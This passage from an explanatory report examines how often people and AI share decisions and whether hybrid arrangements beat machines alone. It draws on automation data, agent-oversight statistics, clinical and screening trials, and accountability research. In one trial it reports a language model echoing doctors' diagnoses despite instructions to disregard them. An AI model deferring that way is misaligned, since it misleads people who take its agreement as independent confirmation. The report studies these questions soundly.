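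The Forum warns that its figures compare proportions, not amounts. If total work grew by 20% by 2030, the amount of shared work would grow by about a third, even though its share rose by only three points. Employers also gave these answers by January 2025, before the rapid growth of AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running a program or sending a message.

### Gartner's forecasts for companies and governments

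The consultancy Gartner (2025) predicts that by 2027 AI agents will have "augmented or automated" half of all business decisions. This figure combines advice with automation, so the prediction would come true whether agents advised people on 45% of decisions and made 5% alone, or advised on 5% and made 45% alone. In the second case, people would have lost control of nearly half the decisions. Gartner calls its predictions "strategic assumptions" for planning, and its announcement doesn't explain how it arrived at them.

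Gartner (2026) predicts that at least 80% of governments will use agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. This figure is a share of governments, so a government that used an agent only to renew parking permits would count as much as one that automated its whole benefits system. Gartner also expects that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explainable AI and a human in the loop for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens.

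Together these predictions describe many hybrid systems, but Gartner uses "human in the loop" loosely. In its description, people keep authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases. Under such a rule, an officer might see a refused rent claim only if the claimant appealed.

Again, the announcement does not explain how Gartner reached its percentages. It cites a survey of 138 people in government organisations, but the answers it reports are about other topics, such as outdated computer systems and reasons for building public trust. Gartner sells advice on adopting this technology, so it gains if clients expect rapid change.

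### Augmented and automated conversations with Claude

Records of what people do with AI are better evidence than forecasts, but much of the detailed public data comes from a single developer, Anthropic. It has its AI model, Claude, classify samples of users' conversations. A conversation counts as automated if the user gives Claude a task and little further input. It counts as augmented if the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check their work, or tries to learn something.

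In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared results for Claude.ai, its chat service, over ten months. In "directive" conversations, the most hands-off kind of automated use, the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with minimal discussion.

| Conversations on Claude.ai | Augmented | Automated | Of which directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
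| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In August, users appeared to be rapidly learning to hand over whole tasks, but about half of the change had reversed by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate, but it still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation. With so few readings, it is hard to tell a trend from ordinary variation.

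In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that augmented use of the chat service had risen slightly again by February. But Claude's ratings of how much autonomy users gave it in these conversations also rose, so two measures of much the same thing conflicted. The mix of uses also changed. For example, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, and many of those have nothing to do with decisions at work.

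Meanwhile, coding tasks were moving from the chat service to Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The chat statistics exclude this work, so they can stay steady even as people automate more work overall.

Most use through the API was automated in November 2025. The automated share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but this may partly reflect a change in what Anthropic was counting rather than companies bringing people back into the work. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a large part of the API traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests that Anthropic counts as separate tasks. Over the same three months, automated sales outreach and automated monitoring and trading on financial markets each at least doubled their share of the traffic.

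The labels are also a poor guide to who made a decision. A manager might ask Claude for a dismissal letter in a single instruction, then spend an hour checking the facts and rewriting it. Anthropic would class the conversation as automated because it cannot see that later work. Another manager might discuss an employee with Claude at length and then do whatever it recommends, and that conversation would count as augmented.

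### The autonomy score

By the June edition, Anthropic thought chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI. It had Claude rate how much each conversation left to the AI's judgement, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), and gave no new overall split between augmented and automated use.

Claude Code, a coding agent, scored on average 0.37 points higher than the chat service and Cowork, a related product for longer tasks. About two-thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more of the same kind of work in Claude Code. Someone writing a blog post in chat or Cowork typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction.

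Claude Code users also choose Anthropic's most capable models more often, but the gap remains when the model is held constant. Among sessions that used the mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. How much people delegate therefore seems to depend on the product's design as well as the model's capability, which is a reason to doubt that better models alone will determine the degree of automation.

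People stayed more involved in better-paid work. Users took about one and a half times as many turns in conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations as in conversations about tasks from the lowest-paid third, and Claude produced more in each turn. If pay is a rough guide to how much is at stake, people and machines may be sharing the more important work. But these conversations also tend to produce longer and more complicated documents, which could need more discussion regardless of the stakes.

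Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and over a third thought it would then be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks alone. Respondents were unusually likely to work in computing or mathematics (about 30%, compared with 4% of American workers). They were also predicting what AI could do, and employers may still want a person to do that work. When asked what they hoped for in ten years, more than half described collaborating with AI on meaningful work.

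### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users of the agent Claude Code changed the way they supervised it as they gained experience. The agent originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

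Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it only about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.) These users moved from approval to intervention, so the agent's actions took effect unless somebody stopped them.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still actively monitor the agent. Their higher interruption rate only partly supports this, because interrupting is the only way to stop the agent once approvals are turned off. Users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, since they can reject a bad action when the agent asks. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

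Anthropic looked at nearly a million individual actions, such as editing a file or looking up a record, taken by agents that companies had built on Claude. About 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Humans were involved in 87% of actions in simple tasks, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Wu would expect the opposite, since he wants people to concentrate on the hard cases. Anthropic's explanation is that a complex task can take so many steps that approving each one becomes impractical.

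The 73% could be too low, because a company might review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Claude made these classifications, and privacy restrictions prevented anyone from checking them against the underlying records. Jobs that need many small actions count for more than jobs that need few, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, and from 14 August new sessions on three of the company's paid plans would by default stop asking for approval of each action. Approvals on those plans will probably become rarer, even among users who would have been willing to keep giving them.

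### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) came closer to counting decisions. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Software listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do and when the work was finished, and execution decisions were about how to do the work, such as which files to change.

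On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, twice as many as when the user kept control of execution. Claude also took more actions per instruction when the user seemed to be an expert on the task, about 12 compared with five for a novice. A person who delegates a great deal may therefore understand the work better than one who delegates little.

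People and Claude both contributed to the typical session, but Anthropic had to credit each decision to one or the other, so a choice that Claude proposed and the user improved could not count as shared. The 70% and 20% are averages over seven months, so they do not show whether people were giving up control during that time. The study also left out sessions that ran without a user present, which are the most automated and, according to Anthropic, a substantial share of activity.

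### Moderation decisions in the European Union

The best alternative to a developer's data comes from the European Union. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms must tell users why they restricted a post or an account, and send a record of each decision to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion decisions that 367 platforms had submitted over the previous 180 days. The platforms labelled 43% of them fully automated.

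This count covers real decisions on a very large scale, but the 43% doesn't show a trend, and the other 57% combines partly automated decisions with those that people made alone. The database also leaves out decisions to do nothing, such as when software flags a post and a moderator leaves it up, because the platform has no restriction to report.

The labels are less reliable than the size of the database suggests, because the platforms fill in the records themselves. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million records from eight large social networks with the companies' own summary reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled most of its decisions as fully automated. X labelled almost none as automated, even though it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram labelled no decisions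 as fully automated, although Meta, which owns both, reported extensive automated moderation in its summaries.

Facebook and Instagram supplied about 237 million of the 630 million records, or 38%. If Meta had labelled half of them as fully automated, the automated share across the eight networks would have been 19 points higher, even with no change in moderation. A large rise or fall in the European figure could therefore result solely from one company changing its labels.

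Even the number of decisions is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube, excluding advertisements, reported about 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative under its rules, but the database contained only about 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million and submitted 150,000 to the database. The Commission had introduced common templates for the summaries that July, partly to make such comparisons possible.

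### Tasks, conversations and decisions

The Forum's figures are shares of tasks, Anthropic's are mostly shares of conversations or actions, and the European figure is a share of decisions. These shares can move in different directions in the same office. Suppose a department handles 1,000 rent claims a month, with five tasks for each. Software does three of the tasks: fetching the records, calculating the entitlement and sending the letter. An officer does the fourth, checking the tenancy. The fifth is the decision, which the software proposes and the officer approves.

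| | Tasks by people | Tasks by software | Tasks by both | Decisions by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Software also checks the tenancy | 0% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Officer also stops approving | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An employer survey would show more automation when the software takes over the tenancy check, even though people and software would still share every decision. When the officer stops approving, shared decisions fall from 100% to zero, but software's share of tasks rises by only 20 percentage points.

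An AI developer's data would differ again. If officers asked a chatbot to help them word 50 difficult letters, the developer would record 50 conversations, which it would probably class as augmented, and have no record of the other 950 claims. If the department's software instead sent the developer three requests per claim, the developer would record 3,000 automated requests for 1,000 decisions. Its data also covers only work that involves its own model, so it cannot show how much work people still do without AI.

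The number of augmented conversations can grow even while their share of the total falls. On Claude.ai, that share fell from 56% to 52% between January and November 2025. If the total number of conversations had doubled in that time, the number of augmented ones would still have grown by 86%.

To determine whether shared decisions are becoming more common, researchers would need to sample decisions at random from many organisations, including those that use no AI, and repeat this every year with the same definitions. For each decision, they would need to record what the software did, whether a person examined the case before the decision took effect, whether that person could change the result, and how much was at stake. Without a record of the stakes, billions of deleted spam posts would outweigh a few thousand dismissals.

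The European Commission's *API and Schema* explains how platforms should submit records to the European database. Each record has one field for whether software detected the content and another for how far the decision was automated, with "partially" among the possible answers. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing type of record for individual decisions, but notes that it was designed for a single domain.

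A benefits department could adapt it but would have to break "partially" down further. The word covers both an officer who spends 15 minutes on a claim and one who approves it in ten seconds, so nominal review would count as shared decision-making. The department would also have to record how the system around each decision works. In an office that uses referral, software might decide 900 claims alone and officers the other 100. A count of individual decisions would then include no shared ones, although Wu would call the arrangement a hybrid.

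## Do people and machines together decide better than machines alone?

Studies of whether people and machines decide better together use two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Some compare the team with a person working alone. Others compare it with whichever of the two performs better alone. The second comparison is stricter, and it tests for complementarity, which means that the team outperforms both the person and the machine.

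Suppose officers alone decide 80% of rent claims correctly, the software alone decides 90% correctly, and officers who see the software's advice decide 86% correctly. The advice makes the officers more accurate, but they are still less accurate than the software alone. If the law requires an officer to decide, the software alone is not an option, so only the comparison between officers with and without advice matters. A department that is free to choose needs to compare officers who see the advice with the software alone.

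### The evidence from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It converted their 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

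Teams of people and machines outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.23. The result against the better partner varied widely with the task and with which partner was stronger.

| Results included | Team compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
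| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Deciding whether to grant a benefit is a decision task, and writing the letter that explains a refusal is a creation task. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, so the gain in those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

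One experiment in the collection shows why it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone. It used the same set-up for several tasks, including two in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

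If a person keeps every answer on which she and the AI agree, the team beats its better member only if she settles disagreements better than she would by always following that member. Assuming that participants kept the agreed answers and that their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, rough arithmetic suggests that they settled about 60% of disagreements correctly for the hotel reviews, where always siding with the AI would have settled 69% correctly. For the birds, they settled about 86% correctly, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

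Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, because they compared different experiments and did not vary people's skill. They also found that showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

The experiments may not represent ordinary work. Researchers chose the tasks, often used their own test platforms, and tested crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. The collection also leaves out any task that a person or an AI could not attempt alone. But journals' preference for positive results is unlikely to explain the loss, because it would have made the teams look better.

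### Doctors using language models

Trials with language models have mostly found the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

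The doctors with GPT-4 typically scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model beforehand, while the doctors received no training in using it, so better prompts may explain part of the gap. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that the model should diagnose patients unsupervised. Doctors had already selected and summarised the facts in each case, which is a large part of diagnosis.

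The follow-up study *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way of working together would help. It used the same cases, with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. One group saw the model's opinion first. The other wrote down their own answers, then pasted them into the system and could revise them.

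| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the model's opinion | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the model's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both ways of working improved on the doctors' unaided scores by more than Goh and colleagues had found, so the design of the system probably matters. But by Everett and colleagues' count, only 8% of these doctors were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The group that answered first may also owe some of its gain to a second look at the case. The model's lead over the two assisted groups was not statistically significant, but the researchers scored only 30 of its answers, so this is weak evidence that the teams were equally good.

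Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors influenced the model. In a sample of cases where the model answered first, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time. When the model received the doctor's answers along with the case, this rose to 48%, despite instructions to disregard them. The model's agreement may therefore be a repetition of the doctor's opinion rather than independent confirmation.

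A newer model produced a larger gain, but doctors using it still did no better than the model alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a tool running on Llama-4 Scout that supplied an answer and cited its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, and 37 of the 46 improved.

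The study's counts imply that the tool's own answer was right in 644 of those decisions, or 87.5%. In 219 decisions, either the doctor or the tool was right at first, but not both. Always following the tool would have given the right answer in 171 of these (78%), whereas the doctors ended up right in 141 (64%).

The cited sources had mixed effects. When the tool was right and the doctor wrong, doctors switched to the tool's answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they did not. When the tool was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the tool's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they did not. The second comparison covers only 48 cases. The doctors also judged for themselves whether a source supported an answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been quicker to think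 that it did.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review, found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In the two with comparable scores for diagnosis and treatment, doctors using a language model did about 5 percentage points better than doctors without one, but a similar study in a new setting could plausibly find anything from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors using it did not always outperform it.

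These trials put doctors at a greater disadvantage than real medicine would, because the doctor and the model read the same text. A doctor who examines a patient may notice something that nobody wrote down, but with a written case, the overlap that Amin and colleagues describe is almost complete. The doctors also would not have had to answer to a patient for a mistake, which may have affected how they checked the model's advice.

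### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest medical evidence comes from real patients in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this standard or to screening supported by AI.

The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The software therefore both sorted the mammograms and advised the radiologists, who still read every one.

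The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, reported by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
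| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI support did not make them more than 20% more common. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its aim but did not prove a reduction. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

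The human-machine team clearly did better than people alone, even two people. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer, so some of the extra detections may not have benefited patients.

MASAI also had no group in which the software decided alone, but the comparison of software versions gives some idea of what would happen. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. If a clinic had let it clear every mammogram with a lower score, the other 13% would have been missed. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, which would reduce the missed share to 6.5%.

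The older version also gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. The software and the radiologists therefore seem to make different mistakes, which is necessary for a team to outperform both. But the 44% cut in reading implies that two radiologists read roughly one mammogram in eight, while fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer, so someone still had to decide which high scores were worth following up.

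Other medical trials leave out different comparisons. Sánchez describes an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, it caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of healthy patients, with no specialist checking its results. The trial did not test whether a specialist would have improved them. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 55% of patients when software pointed out possible growths, compared with 40% without it. That trial did not compare doctors using the software with the software alone.

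Sánchez also cites a before-and-after study that may show the loss of skill Bainbridge warned about. After doctors had used AI routinely, their detection rate in unassisted colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though such a study cannot establish that the AI caused the fall.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

In MASAI the radiologists could see the software's marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the mammogram to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. This method did better than conventional reading, though the radiologists still did all of the initial reading.

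*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep judgements separate. In a benefits department, it would work as follows.

1. An officer decides the claim without seeing the software's answer, and the software decides it too.
2. If they agree, their answer is the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second officer decides, and her answer is final.

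The software's answer is therefore overturned only if both officers reject it. If *p* is the chance that an officer is right and *m* the chance that the software is right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the formula that Berger and colleagues give can be rearranged as

accuracy = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*² − *m*(1 − *p*)²

The second term is the share of claims on which both officers correct a mistake by the software, and the third is the share on which both reject a correct answer.

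Suppose the officers are right 80% of the time and the software 85%. The officers correct the software's wrong decisions on 9.6% of all claims and overturn its right ones on 3.4%, so the tree is right on 91.2% of claims. A majority vote of three officers would be right on 89.6%. The tree would also need an average of 1.29 officers per claim, compared with 2.32 for a vote in which the third officer decides only when the first two disagree.

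If the first officer saw the software's answer before deciding, much of this benefit could disappear. If she adopted that answer on half the claims where she would otherwise have disagreed, those claims would never reach the second officer, and the tree's gain over the software would fall from 6.2 points to 3.1.

Judging separately is not enough if the officers tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they had the same training or were misled by the same forged tenancy agreement. Suppose that in half of cases the second officer always gives the same answer as the first, and judges independently in the rest. Each officer is still right 80% of the time.

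| Accuracy of software alone | Tree, if officers' mistakes are unrelated | Tree, if officers often make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91.2% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 86.4% |
| 95% | 94.4% | 87.2% |

The tree improves on software that is considerably better than the officers, provided the officers' mistakes are unrelated. If the officers share many mistakes, the tree barely improves on software that is right 85% of the time. If the software is right 90% of the time, the department would do better without the officers.

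Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets in which people and machines had already judged the same cases. Two contained skin cancer images, two contained geopolitical forecasts, one contained videos that might be deepfakes, and one contained predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree beat a three-person majority vote on all six, by 2.3 percentage points (rearrests) to 10.4 points (one of the skin cancer sets). It needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, and it also beat votes by 15 people.

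But the machine alone beat the tree on all six datasets, including the rearrest data, where it was only slightly better than people. Berger and colleagues measured how often people agreed with each other and with the machine, and their model predicted this result from those rates. On five of the datasets, people agreed with each other more than they agreed with the machine, so the second person often repeated the first person's mistake.

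The tests reused old answers, so nobody worked within the tree. In a live system, the second officer might guess that she is seeing a claim because of a disagreement, and an officer who knows that a colleague may settle the claim could take less care. Even so, the tree is better than approval for accountability, because somebody has reached every final decision by her own reasoning and can explain it to a tribunal.

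The department could also adjust which mistakes the tree makes. If it recommended refusal only when a claimant almost certainly did not qualify, most refusals would need two officers to agree. This would protect claimants who qualify, but the department would also pay a larger number who do not.

### When each arrangement helps

Machine advice works best when people are better at the task than the machine but it still catches some of their mistakes, as in the bird example. When the machine is clearly better and both have the same evidence, its advice usually makes the person more accurate, but the two together are still less accurate than the machine alone. A department that could lawfully automate such decisions would gain no accuracy by leaving them to a person advised by the machine.

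If the law or the public requires a person to be involved, the confirmation tree is a good candidate, provided that the software is at least as accurate as the officers. For screening large numbers of people, MASAI supports letting software decide how much human attention each case gets. It does not support letting software clear the low-risk cases alone, because one radiologist still read each of those.

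When people have information that the machine lacks, giving each a separate part of the decision may work better than having both make the whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend exploring this approach but found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. In those experiments, the human-machine teams did slightly better than the better partner alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

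### A trial for current models

GPT-4 and Llama-4 Scout are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these trials probably understate what a machine can now do alone. They give less indication of how well people would work with a better model. To settle the matter, a trial would need to randomly assign real cases to people alone or to one of three arrangements using the same current model: people with advice, a confirmation tree, or a referral system. Officers would have their usual workload and could ring a landlord or visit a flat.

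Researchers could test the machine without giving it a separate group of cases, by recording its answer to every case before anyone worked on it and not acting on that answer. They would then need a reliable way to establish the right decision. For rent claims, a panel of experienced officers could investigate each claim thoroughly without knowing how the department had decided it. The panel would also have to check claims on which the people and the machine all agreed, because otherwise their shared mistakes would count as correct decisions.

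The trial would have to be large. If one arrangement was right 88% of the time and another 90%, the trial would need about 3,800 cases per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each officer handled many of them. Goh and colleagues had 244 completed cases in total, and Everett and colleagues had 254. MASAI was large enough, but its final results came almost five years after the first participant joined, because cancers take time to appear. A benefits office could learn the right answers within weeks, so its trial might finish before the model being tested became obsolete.

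## Does holding people accountable make them check the machine?

The doctors in the trials of language models did not have to answer to a patient for a wrong diagnosis. Supporters of human review expect people who do have to answer for a decision to check the machine more carefully. A few experiments have tested this, mostly with students in short simulations. They suggest that accountability can help, depending on what people have to answer for.

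### Two ways to misuse advice

Automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, leads to two kinds of mistake, which Skitka calls omission and commission errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. A benefits officer makes an omission error if she misses a forged tenancy agreement because the software did not flag it. She makes a commission error if she follows the software's refusal even though a payslip in the file contradicts it.

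People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Barot describes an experiment in which people who had seen a program make mistakes chose human forecasts over the program's, even though the human forecasts were wrong up to twice as often. In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people routinely prefer worse-performing humans to better machines in hospitals, in courthouses and on the roads, and that this preference will do more harm as machines improve. Accountability therefore has to do more than make reviewers disagree with the machine more often.

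*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on software. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that cockpit design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained airline pilots.

Accurate software makes the problem worse, because a reviewer who rarely finds an error has little reason to keep looking. Suppose the software gets 2% of rent claims wrong and an officer reviews 200 a day. Even if she checks every file thoroughly, about 196 of her checks each day change nothing. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, she would see about one error a week. If she skips a check and misses a mistake, she probably never hears about it, because the claimant gives up or appeals to somebody else months later.

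### Accountability in a flight simulator

In Skitka's experiment, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights, which took a little over an hour in total. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when the plane passed certain points on a map, and watched for gauges entering a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

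There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

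The aid improved the students' overall performance but led them into mistakes that students without it hardly ever made. Almost a quarter of those who had it followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Telling officers that their software makes mistakes may therefore do little to make them check it.

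Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar simulation to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. They told some students they would have to answer for their overall performance, and others for only one part of it: decision accuracy, response speed, or target tracking. Another group did not have to answer for anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, but accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit. So a department that asks its officers to explain only why they cleared so few files should not expect them to check the machine more.

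The three researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in attention. The students made commission errors because they failed to take in the other information and because they believed the aid was more reliable than their own judgement. Accountability can make someone pay more attention, but an officer who believes the software is more reliable may still follow it after reading the whole file.

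The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on how well they did. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar link between feeling accountable and checking the automation, among both students and pilots.

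This link does not prove that feeling accountable made pilots check more, since a conscientious pilot is likely to do both. Pilots may also already feel so responsible for a flight that a researcher's instructions add little. If so, new accountability rules would change experienced professionals' behaviour less than students'.

In another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, this one and the one by Skitka,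 Mosier and Burdick. Wilkins also pointed out that nobody knew how long the effect lasts. This matters for a benefits office, where an officer may review claims for years.

### Answering for the result or for the reasoning

An officer can answer for the outcome of a decision or for the process she used to reach it. Under outcome accountability, she has to explain herself if she refused a claim she should have granted. Under process accountability, she has to explain why she trusted the tax record, even if the refusal was correct.

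Researchers have often preferred to hold people accountable for their process rather than their results, because laboratory studies suggest that pressure for results makes people anxious and less thoughtful. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) thought these studies were too short and too predictable to settle the question. They ran a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Some forecasters were accountable for their accuracy, some for their process, and some equally for both. The process score depended on how useful other trained forecasters found a person's written reasons, and on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often.

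The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them by their squared distance from what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.5.

| What forecasters answered for | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

A separate group that was not held accountable scored 0.41, but its members had joined in a different way and had no training, so the comparison is less reliable. Process accountability had its own advantage, because forecasters held to it wrote explanations that were more useful to other people.

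The forecasters had no machine to advise them, and they soon learned whether they had been right. A benefits office often never learns whether a decision was right, because a wrongly refused claimant may not appeal and a wrongly paid one has no reason to complain. Outcome accountability would therefore require the department to reinvestigate a sample of claims. It can also be unfair to an officer who made a sensible decision based on a false document that nobody could have detected. The department also cannot hold officers accountable only for results, because a tribunal needs the reasons for their decisions.

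### Paying people to decide for themselves

In Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, the consequence is money, and nobody has to explain anything. Their argument is that people can rely too much on a machine without being careless, because checking takes effort. In their model, a person accepts the machine's answer if

*P*(machine) ≥ *P*(person) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

The two *P*s are the machine's and the person's chances of being right, *λ* is the effort of working out the answer, *γ* is the reward for a correct decision, and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one.

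Suppose an officer is right about 95% of claims when she works them out herself, and the software is right about 90%. She gains one point for a correct decision, loses four for a mistake, and counts the effort of working out a claim as a loss of half a point. Being right rather than wrong is therefore worth five points to her, so the effort is worthwhile only if it raises her accuracy by more than 0.5/5, or 10 percentage points. She accepts the answers of any software that is right at least 85% of the time, including this software, even though she would make half as many mistakes by deciding for herself. If the reward and the penalty were three times as large, the threshold would rise to about 92% and she would work out the claims herself.

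The model assumes that every mistake is discovered. If only a share *q* of mistakes is discovered, and the department treats the rest as correct decisions, the stakes shrink from *γ* + *β* to *q*(*γ* + *β*). If one mistake in five were discovered, the officer would accept software that was right only 45% of the time. Discovering three times as many mistakes would have the same effect on her as tripling the reward and the penalty, and would be fairer than punishing a few unlucky officers more harshly.

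Holstein and colleagues tested the effect of rewards on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. The researchers paid each participant in one of three ways.

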